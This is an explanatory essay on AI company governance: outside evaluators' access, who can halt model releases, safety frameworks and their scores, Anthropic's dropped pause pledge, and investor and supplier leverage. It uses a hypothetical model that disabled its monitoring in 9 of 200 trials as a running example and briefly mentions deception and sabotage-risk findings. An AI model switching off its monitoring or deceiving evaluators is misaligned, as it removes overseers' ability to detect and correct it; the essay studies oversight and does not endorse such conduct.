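In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic began in October with six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table also draws on the assessors' announcements, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

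| Assessor | What it sees | Who gets its findings | Who can redact | If it objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee would | Anthropic and the public | Anthropic, for non-public information | It can publish its disagreement and disclose that Anthropic made redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models, training data, test results and flagged behaviour, plus conversations with staff | The public, in two reports | OpenAI, for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | It can explain publicly how the limits affected its conclusions |
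| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, test runs and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI, for confidential information | It can use OpenAI's dispute procedure and publish |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and many transcripts | The public, and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI, which also bars publication of results on internal-only models | It can appeal to executives and then to the committee |
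| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Mainly OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI's researchers decide what to change |

None of these assessors can stop a release; as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, evaluators can look and warn. But they can affect what a company does. For example, METR (2026) found one conclusion in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report inadequately supported and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The objection seems to have changed the report, but that isn't evidence that anyone delayed or altered a model.

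In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told different readers. In the public report, Anthropic put the acceleration of its research by AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. A director who had read only the public version would have thought the company further from its threshold than its staff did.

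The public cannot check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In METR's earlier assessment of four companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, redactions removed almost nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Deeper access may expose assessors to more secrets that a company has good reason to protect. But that reason doesn't apply to the company's own directors, who can lawfully see the redacted material, so every assessment contract should require the assessor to send them an unredacted copy of the report.

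Transluce's contract comes closest to this. Transluce has much less access than METR has at Anthropic, and says its access isn't "employee-like", but its complete findings go to a committee that can halt a release. A report like this could also change the directors' legal position. Directors can rely on a reassuring report from a competent expert, but once they have received a critical one, they can't claim that nobody warned them.

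OpenAI's programme drew complaints almost immediately. Safety researchers told NPR that it fell far short of what Altman had promised. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment to "one part of one model's training", and OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Apollo might be unable to reach any finding, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026). Apollo can at least say so publicly, and an attentive board would ask its managers why.

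Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can be a real check on Anthropic either, arguing that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has and that METR's staff are too close socially to the people they assess. METR acknowledges the social ties. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from frontier companies' employees, but it uses a large amount of free computing from the companies. Anthropic's power to revoke METR's authority is the more serious problem, because an assessor that fears losing access has a reason to soften its criticism. Giving the assessor a fixed term that only the independent directors could end early would reduce that pressure.

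Companies also choose who assesses them. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

### The White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI have also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, companies that signed it promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

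The accord's effect, like that of the assessors' contracts, will depend on an auditor's access, its freedom to publish and the consequences of its objections. Each company will presumably negotiate these terms. OpenAI already presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If they do, a company can meet its pledge with a few weeks of selective access. An internal safety team could keep checking after the outside assessors leave. It would add little if it reported to the head of product, but if it reported to independent directors, it could be the committee staff that most boards lack.

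### Signs that a board is poorly informed

Directors can check most of these signs themselves, and an investigator with access to the minutes and board papers can find them afterwards:

- The papers give conclusions without numbers, such as "testing complete" with no count of trials or failures.
- Directors learn of launches or incidents from the news, as some of OpenAI's directors did with ChatGPT.
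- Weeks pass between the day an engineer first records a fault and the day a director hears of it. The dates are easy to compare, and a lengthening gap is a warning even if each fault turns out to be minor.
- Every safety report comes through the same executive, and no director has spoken privately with the people who run the tests.
- Results arrive after the company has announced a launch date.
- Outside assessors have seen a fuller version of a risk report than the directors have.
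- The board hasn't asked for a single transcript, rejected a paper or changed a decision in a year. The company may have had an unusually good year, but it's more likely that the directors are seeing only what managers expect them to approve.

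## Checking who can halt a model release

A board that receives every test result may still be unable to stop a launch, because executives usually decide first. An investigator can find out who could stop it by following a single worrying result through the company. Suppose that, a week before a launch, one of the five main companies found, as Larkfield's engineer did, that the model had switched off its monitoring software in 9 of 200 trials. The investigator would ask who produces the evidence, who recommends a response, who decides, who can overrule the decision, and who hears about it afterwards.

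Companies answer these questions, some much better than others, in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks. They revise these frameworks often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so anyone tracing a real decision should first look for a newer version, especially of the four frameworks from 2025. The first row below is based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). "Not named" means the framework gives the job to nobody in particular.

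| Framework and edition | Produces evidence | Recommends | Decides | May overrule | Told afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Internal experts | Nobody separately, but staff and usually outsiders criticise the draft | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, through its general power over executives | Board, trust and at least 200 staff in full; the public with redactions |
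| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Technical staff | Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees | Chief executive or a delegate | The board, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The committee; staff who ask for a summary; the public, for major launches |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | Internal testers | Not named | An internal governance function, not further identified | Not named | Perhaps governments, if the public is at material risk |
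| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (February 2025) | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several disciplines | A leadership team, members not named | Not named | Not named |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | The public, through evaluation results |

### A worrying result at Anthropic

Anthropic's experts describe the danger from all of the company's public models and some internal ones in a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors who disagree could order the executives to withdraw the model, but customers may already be using it by then.

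One important exception concerns the argument that AI systems like Anthropic's are imposing a high risk on the world, but that Anthropic's own models add little because competitors' models are dangerous anyway. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This is the closest thing the trust has to a veto over a release. However, someone has to judge whether the argument plays a major role, and because interpreting the policy is one of the officer's duties, the officer has a large say in whether their own decision goes to the board.

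Risk Reports appear every three to six months, not with every launch. Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but it could still release a modest upgrade with a new fault between reports. The main check would then be the requirement that the officer approve relevant deployment decisions.

The first two people to hold that job, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were co-founders. A co-founder can stand up to the chief executive more easily than a junior employee can, but a delay might also lower the value of his shares, which are worth billions of dollars. The officer also proposes changes to the policy and is among those who receive reports that colleagues have broken it. An outsider with no shares would be more independent, though probably slower to understand the evidence.

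### A worrying result at the other four companies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, judges how dangerous the model would be with its safeguards in place, and recommends what to do. The chief executive can reject the recommendation, and the group can't hold up a launch by withholding one. The Foundation's committee, which is outside management, can halt the release without the chief executive's agreement. Anthropic, by contrast, normally relies on a second signature from one of its chief executive's colleagues. Neither company normally needs its board's approval before a launch.

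Outsiders can't tell who has the power to halt a model release at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Mark Zuckerberg could probably stop a disputed launch at Meta, and Elon Musk could probably stop one at xAI, but this is a guess based on who controls the companies, since their frameworks don't settle the question.

xAI's record also shows why an investigator should compare the framework with what happened. As Stelling and colleagues point out, xAI's draft framework contained specific danger thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking. The final framework, published the next month, had no such thresholds. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results, despite having committed to share them.

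### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues' study, first published in December 2025, is the most detailed comparison of these documents. The researchers scored each company from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it.

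Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 21%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 16%. Governance scores varied more, with Anthropic at 49%, OpenAI at 35%, xAI at 16%, Meta at 15% and Google DeepMind at 12%. A company that copied the best governance clause from each of its peers would have scored 75%, so a founder writing a framework could borrow most of what she needs. For example, she might take the Responsible Scaling Officer from Anthropic, which scored only 10% for advisory committees, and the advisory group from OpenAI, which scored 90%.

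Within decision-making, the companies scored highest on having a defined procedure for go or no-go decisions. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50%, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all got 75%. But the criterion measures how clear the procedure is, so a company could score well even if its chief executive decides everything alone and nobody else can stop a launch.

The scores rest only on published commitments, so they can differ from ratings that cover more of a company's behaviour. AI Lab Watch, one such rating, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. The scores also reflect Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025, before its biggest rewrite.

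### A governance map and a decision register

A framework describes how decisions should be made. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose two further documents that would help an outsider check whether they are made that way. A governance map lists who holds each power to stop something, who can override that person, and which body must be told about the override. A decision register records what happened each time, and staff must fill in most of each entry before anyone acts on the decision.

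Larkfield's entry might have looked like this:

| Stage | What the register records |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Monday: the engineer reports that the model disabled its monitoring in 9 of 200 trials, and attaches the transcripts |
| Challenge | Tuesday: she asks for a three-month delay to fix the fault |
| Decision | Wednesday: the chief executive, by name, recommends release and explains in writing why he rejects the delay |
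| Can Larkfield still undo it? | Yes, while the model runs only on Larkfield's computers; no, once people can download it |
| What happened | The board's vote, then any incidents after launch |

If the director's papers had included this record, he would have had better information to vote on than "testing complete." The public would see only that the record existed, who was responsible for the decision, whether anyone had challenged it and what happened. An independent supervisor would keep the engineer's name confidential so that the engineer could object without damaging her career.

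Rosenbacke and colleagues also set a standard for companies that claim someone can say no. The company must name a person, not just a committee or a title, and give the date when the arrangement began. It must publish a number that others can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also show that somebody has used the stop or tested it under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened. Anthropic's policy by itself would meet only part of this standard, because it gives a date but lists job titles instead of names and includes no count of changed decisions.

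The number of stops is hard to interpret, because frequent stops may mean that the checkers are alert or that careless teams keep sending them bad models. The authors therefore prefer to count decisions that changed after a challenge, before a stop was needed. They also concede that personal responsibility can push people towards whichever choice is easiest to defend. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. The proposal rests on analogies with other fields rather than a trial at an AI company.

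### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

A decision register would have been useful in February 2026, when Anthropic changed the rule itself. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but it won't follow the stricter industry-wide recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it clearly leads the field, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match.

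In the introduction to its new policy, Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It gave further reasons when it announced the change (Anthropic, 2026). Governments had done less than it had hoped. Some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, and a RAND report had called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Test results were also more ambiguous than expected. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't prove that it was high either.

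Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite as an Anthropic employee, adds a reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that matters more for governance. He felt enormous pressure to find that models fell below the higher thresholds, because declaring that a model had crossed one could have forced the company to pause. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call, but a rule that penalizes a company for finding danger gives its staff a reason not to find it, much as a founder who will lose control if a signal is bad has a reason to manipulate it.

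The old rule was close to taking effect when Anthropic replaced it. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic 2026). Two weeks later, the new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, so the timing does not show that Opus 4.6 caused it. Anthropic also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which included some of what the old threshold would have required.

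Under the policy's amendment rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the trust. The trust could therefore advise against dropping the pledge but couldn't forbid it, and its appointees did not yet have a majority on the board. Anthropic's announcement explains the company's reasoning but doesn't describe a board vote or the trust's advice. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* attributes to a board member a remark about not tying the company to the mast, but Karnofsky used almost the same words, so the remark is weak evidence of what directors thought.

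Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval to choose the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. These are mostly information rights, and the trust still has no veto over changes to the policy.

Critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the old policy let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They worry that it is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports. On balance, they prefer honesty about the company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. As an easy improvement, they suggest requiring the board to sign off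 before Anthropic deploys a model above a certain capability level.

One reader who commented on Karnofsky's post was harsher. The reader had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, and was more saddened that Karnofsky, like Dario Amodei, seemed to be shirking responsibility over government regulation. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if only strong regulation can stop careless companies from setting the pace, Anthropic should campaign for it more actively. Anthropic says it still wants governments to act on AI safety, but calls this a long-term project.

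Karnofsky's best defence of the change is that no frontier company would have paused alone for long. If he's right, the change made little difference to safety, but the old pledge had also misled people, and he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave. In practice, the pledge did make pausing the default, so executives who wanted to continue had to justify an exception. Under the new policy, they can continue by default but have to explain their reasons in a report. A company that wants such a pledge to last would have to require the trust's consent to any change, because the people bound by the old pledge could propose removing it and needed only the board's agreement.

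### Releases that changed

Safety concerns have delayed or altered a release in a few documented cases. In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, including classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers), because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model wouldn't help people build chemical or biological weapons. Under the policy, the decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff explained in a report to the board and the public why the protections were adequate. Karnofsky recalls that colleagues later hesitated to weaken them because they would have to explain the change in the next update. He believes that Anthropic wouldn't have had such strong protections without something like the policy. His account is an insider's judgement, but it is unusually direct evidence that a written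 rule changed a product.

Outsiders influenced the same model. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined an early version and advised against releasing it. Anthropic trained the model further and launched a later version. Apollo and Anthropic's own researchers knew about the problem, but Anthropic decided what to do. It might have fixed the problem without Apollo's advice, since the tested version was unfinished.

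In July 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would delay the release of a model that anyone would be able to download, saying the company needed more time for safety tests. OpenAI's researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even this version fell below the company's "High" threshold, and OpenAI released the model in August. It isn't clear whether the group had asked for the delay.

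No board or independent committee in these cases publicly stopped a release that executives wanted. The cases are better evidence that staff, written rules and outside testers can influence executives than that anyone can overrule them.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Companies seldom announce the models they hold back, and a committee may treat its work as confidential. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release. When managers expect a refusal and never propose a launch, there is no trace of it. A committee that approves everything without reading it therefore has the same public record as one that managers respect.

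A small calculation shows how little an outsider can learn from this record. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a committee works and that it never acts. If a working committee's interventions become public in only one year out of ten, three years of silence lower her estimate that it works from 50% to

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 1) = 42%.

Now suppose the company publishes a decision register, and a working committee would change at least one decision in nine years out of ten. A single year with no changes would lower her estimate that the committee works to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or 9%. The probabilities are invented, but the difference is large enough that an investor or attorney general should ask for the register before drawing conclusions from a clean record. They should also read the entries, because a committee that knows people are counting its changes can log trivial ones.

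A company can also test whether its committee can halt a release before a dangerous model exists. A week before a scheduled launch, it could give the committee a realistic but invented test failure, with an outside observer present, and measure the time until an engineer blocks the release. If the committee's members can't reach each other before launch day, or the engineer refuses to act without the chief executive's permission, the company has found the weakness with a few days' work.

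## Setting what investors and commercial partners may see and block

None of the five companies' safety frameworks gives investors or suppliers a role in release decisions. What they may see and block depends on each company's charter, its investor agreements, and the contracts that fund its chips and data centres.

### The standard venture package

Many American venture deals start from model documents published by the National Venture Capital Association, the industry's trade body. These documents offer investors five main rights, each of which they can negotiate separately.

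| Right | Usual terms | Kind | What it reveals or stops on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and budgets | Yearly and quarterly accounts, often monthly ones, and next year's budget | Information | Spending on computing, and perhaps on safety staff, but no test results |
| Visits | She may inspect the premises and books and question officers at reasonable times | Information | Whatever she thinks to ask about, unless the company calls the answer a trade secret |
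| Observer seat | Her representative attends board meetings and gets the papers, but the company can exclude him from sensitive items | Information | As much as the directors learn at the meetings he attends |
| Protective provisions | Her class of shares can veto a sale of the company, new shares that rank above its own, dividends, large debts and a bigger board | Control | Nothing directly, since releasing a product isn't on the list |
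| Board seat | Her class elects a director | Control, plus a director's access to information | A vote on anything that reaches the board |

Almost none of this concerns safety. The closest clauses are optional promises about cybersecurity, bribery and harassment, which mainly protect the company from losses and lawsuits. Some deals also require the investors' director to approve a few other matters, such as a change in the company's main business or an unusual licence of its technology.

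If Larkfield's fund had held every right in the table except the board seat, it couldn't have vetoed the launch, and its observer would have read the same "testing complete" as the director. The fund might have learned more from a visit, because it could have asked the head of testing how many trials had failed, but only if it had known to ask.

An investor can sometimes use a veto over one thing to get another, so a financial veto helps safety only if its holder cares about safety. If Larkfield needed to borrow $30 million to run the new model, and the fund could veto large debts, the fund could withhold its consent until engineers fixed the fault or until managers agreed to launch sooner.

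Small investors often get none of these rights, and most of them end when a company goes public. The standard terms also let a company withhold information from an investor that competes with it. The big cloud companies, which compete with the AI companies they fund, have negotiated much more than the standard terms provide.

### What the cloud companies obtained

The Federal Trade Commission's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the deals investors and commercial partners have made with AI companies. In January 2024 the commission, which enforces American competition law, ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The public version blacks out many details and often attributes a term to "at least one partnership" without naming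 it.

The cloud companies got large stakes in the AI companies and a share of their revenue. The AI companies committed to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud, which reduced how much the investor could lose. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the AI company, and at least one required advance notice of important decisions. Notice gives a partner time to object, and the objection can matter even without a vote if the partner supplies the AI company's chips.

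The partners also got far more technical information than a venture fund would. The study lists details of the AI companies' models, development methods, finances and customer usage. Some agreements may also let the companies place engineers in each other's offices. The FTC's staff worried that cloud companies could use this knowledge to build competing products. None of the listed information is specifically about safety, but a partner with engineers on site may well hear about a bad test result before an outside director does.

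At least one AI company effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as recent as the ones it sold itself. Such a term could affect safety directly, because the company couldn't launch a new model through its own service first, watch for misuse for a month, and then offer it more widely. A company negotiating such a term should ask for an exception for releases it stages for safety reasons.

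A commercial partner with a say over safety can also bypass the safety checks itself. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve their most capable models before release. In June 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India with an early form of GPT-4 before getting the board's approval. Microsoft first denied using the model, then confirmed it.

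### Microsoft's observer seat

By November 2023, Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but had no right to appoint a director. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman that month, Microsoft had almost no warning. On 29 November, after Altman's return, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the new board. Microsoft executive Dee Templeton took the seat.

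Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. It wrote that the seat had provided insight into the board's work without compromising the board's independence, and that the new board's progress had made the seat unnecessary. Competition authorities in Britain, the European Union and the United States were examining the partnership by then, and Reuters reported that Microsoft was trying to fend off their scrutiny. OpenAI stopped allowing investors to have board observers and promised them regular meetings instead. According to the FTC study, Microsoft would keep receiving information from OpenAI, and those meetings would cover safety and security as well as progress on the mission.

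Microsoft probably lost little by giving up its observer seat on OpenAI's board. An observer hears what directors hear a few times a year, while Microsoft's engineers worked with OpenAI's all the time. But its withdrawal shows that an information right can cause trouble with regulators, because an investor that asks for an observer seat to learn about safety may give them the impression that it wants control.

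### How Britain's competition authority measured influence

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide how much power Microsoft had over OpenAI. Its summary, *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, distinguishes three levels of control. A company has material influence if it can materially influence another company's policy, de facto control if it can control that policy in practice, and full legal control if it owns a controlling interest. The CMA can review a deal that moves a company from one level to the next.

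The CMA concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and Microsoft agreed. It was harder to determine whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control, perhaps by helping to secure Altman's return. The CMA looked at Microsoft's investment and role in governance, its supply of computing power, and its rights to use and sell OpenAI's technology. It found "a high level of material influence" but not control.

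The CMA gave particular weight to OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for computing, and this seems to have decided the case. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier, but in January 2025 the two companies changed their agreement so that Microsoft had only a right of first refusal on most new capacity. The CMA had first asked for comments in December 2023. According to the timeline in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, it formally opened the case on 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day. If the CMA had ruled before the agreement changed, it might have reached a different decision.

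The CMA also closed its cases on Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic in late 2024. It found that Google hadn't acquired material influence. It dropped the Amazon case because Anthropic's British business was too small, so it did not decide how much influence Amazon had. All three decisions were about competition. They are good evidence that a partner can influence a company without voting shares or a director, but they don't show that any partner has influenced a safety decision.

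### Staged funding

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was 27% in October 2025 and has presumably shrunk since, as OpenAI has sold new shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4% after the listing, worth about $160 billion and $147 billion at the offering price. These stakes carry no votes, so any control Amazon and Google have over Anthropic must come from their contracts.

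An investor who pays in instalments can influence a company by threatening to withhold the next one. By the end of June 2026 Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic and had another $15 billion available for it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The conditions on such money matter more than the amount. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, while Amazon's milestones depended on computing capacity. (SoftBank similarly made part of its 2025 investment in OpenAI depend on the company's restructuring.)

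Tying funding to a revenue target makes caution more expensive. Suppose an investor has promised Larkfield $50 million if its revenue reaches $200 million by the end of December. Larkfield is on course for $205 million, but fixing the monitoring fault would delay $10 million of sales until January. It would then end the year at $195 million and lose the $50 million. Larkfield would face this pressure without the investor asking it to release a faulty model, or even knowing that it had one. A company can avoid this by having the agreement extend the deadline for any delay that its independent directors approve for safety reasons.

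### Suppliers as creditors and shareholders

Anthropic's computing contracts commit it to paying three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses what it buys. The table's figures come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year | If Anthropic wants less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | It pays the shortfall |
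| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | It pays the shortfall, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | It can cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered, or cancel for Microsoft's breach |

These minimums are only part of the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's obligations fall due in the year after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

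Broadcom is Anthropic's equipment lessor, lender and shareholder. Under a contract from March 2026, it will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, which Anthropic can use only to pay for the lease. The loans normally carry 9% annual interest, but those issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%. Interest is added to the debt every quarter, so a $1 billion loan would grow by about $93 million in its first year at the lower rate and $136 million at the higher one. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November.

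It was one of seven technology companies that together bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares alongside the public offering. Anthropic announced that the others were AMD, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. The memory-chip makers Samsung and SK hynix had joined Micron in Anthropic's funding round in May.

Cloud companies also sell Anthropic's products. Their marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can therefore affect how much Anthropic sells as well as what it can build, and all three compete with it.

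### Whether leverage outweighs formal rights

Weiss expects suppliers to have leverage even without votes, and adds that large technology companies often invest for strategic reasons, such as early access to new technology or customers for their own products. A profit cap like the one OpenAI used to have does little to restrain these investors, because they get most of what they want through commercial contracts.

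Anthropic's payment obligations add to its suppliers' leverage. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company must keep paying for computing while its customers can leave at any time. If revenue fell during a long pause, Anthropic might have to ask its suppliers for easier terms, and they could ask for something in return.

Other people doubt that investors have this much power. A 2024 forum post, *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, notes that investors often fail to prevent disastrous company decisions, as happened at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to the post, their power probably varies with the company, the kind of decision and the time available. One reader replied that informal power deserves more attention, since Microsoft had no formal control over OpenAI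 in 2023 but could credibly offer to hire its staff.

Anthropic is also less dependent on any one partner than OpenAI was then. Anthropic (2026) said in May that its models are available on all three of the largest clouds, although Amazon remains its main supplier. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company also rents computing from SpaceX and plans to set up its own data centres. If Amazon threatened to cut off Anthropic's access to its chips over a safety decision, Google would willingly sell Anthropic more computing.

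Competition between suppliers protects Anthropic from a demand that only one of them makes. It protects Anthropic much less when they all want the same thing, and they all profit when AI companies buy more computing power, so a company that wanted to grow more slowly for safety reasons couldn't expect a rival supplier to encourage it.

Because of the minimum payments, Amazon would still collect about $2.75 billion for the quarter if Anthropic held back a model for three months. Amazon would therefore have little reason to object as a supplier, but more reason as a shareholder, since a 5% fall in Anthropic's value would cost it $8 billion. Google's interests are more mixed, because a delay at Anthropic would lower the value of its stake but might help its own models.

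Anthropic also has enough money to say no at present. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September and expected to keep about $117 billion from the November share sales. The two sums would cover the coming year's obligations about three and a half times over. The sales also turned $12.5 billion from Google and AMD, which had depended on Anthropic meeting targets, into cash. But Anthropic's obligations will average about $106 billion a year until the end of 2030. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, so it needs to keep growing quickly.

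Zinner notes that the existence of these contractual rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic, and no public example has emerged. The contracts probably give partners little power over whether Anthropic releases a particular model next month. They have a larger effect on how fast Anthropic must grow, even if nobody makes a threat.

### Directors who pass facts to an investor

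An investor with a representative on the board may not need its own information right. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), Delaware's Court of Chancery said that when a director represents an investor on the board, the investor is generally entitled to the same information as the director. If Larkfield's fund had such a director, that director could have shown it the 200 transcripts. The company can limit this access by agreement, or by openly giving a sensitive matter to a committee that excludes the director.

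Sharing is more troubling when the director's other loyalty is to a competitor. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's in March 2023. Shivon Zilis, who left OpenAI's board that same month, has children with Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who was then starting xAI. These ties aren't evidence that either director passed on anything confidential, but they are reasons for a board to require directors to disclose such connections and to decide in advance which papers a conflicted director shouldn't receive.

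### What the stock market learns

A listed company's disclosures go to everyone at once, because American rules generally forbid it to give important facts to favoured investors first unless they agree to keep them confidential. Public shareholders therefore learn more than a small investor in a private company, but rarely early.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, which mostly means important to the share price. A listed company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. No stock market rule sets a similar deadline for reporting a model that switches off its own monitoring. If Larkfield were listed, its lawyers might conclude that a fault affecting 5% of its value was too small to announce, even if the fault could seriously harm other people.

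Vague risk warnings can still expose a company to lawsuits. In 2018 Google found that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, didn't mention this in its next two quarterly reports, which told investors that its risks hadn't materially changed. A federal appeals court let shareholders sue, partly because a warning that something might happen can mislead when it already has. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. A listed AI company that warns its models "may" evade oversight should check whether they already have.

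Public disclosure also has gaps. Anthropic filed its main supply and funding contracts with its prospectus, but it blacked out Google's revenue targets and the capacity figures tied to Amazon's funding. Companies may withhold details that are confidential and not material. An outsider can see that some of the funding depends on revenue but can't work out whether a three-month delay would put that funding at risk.

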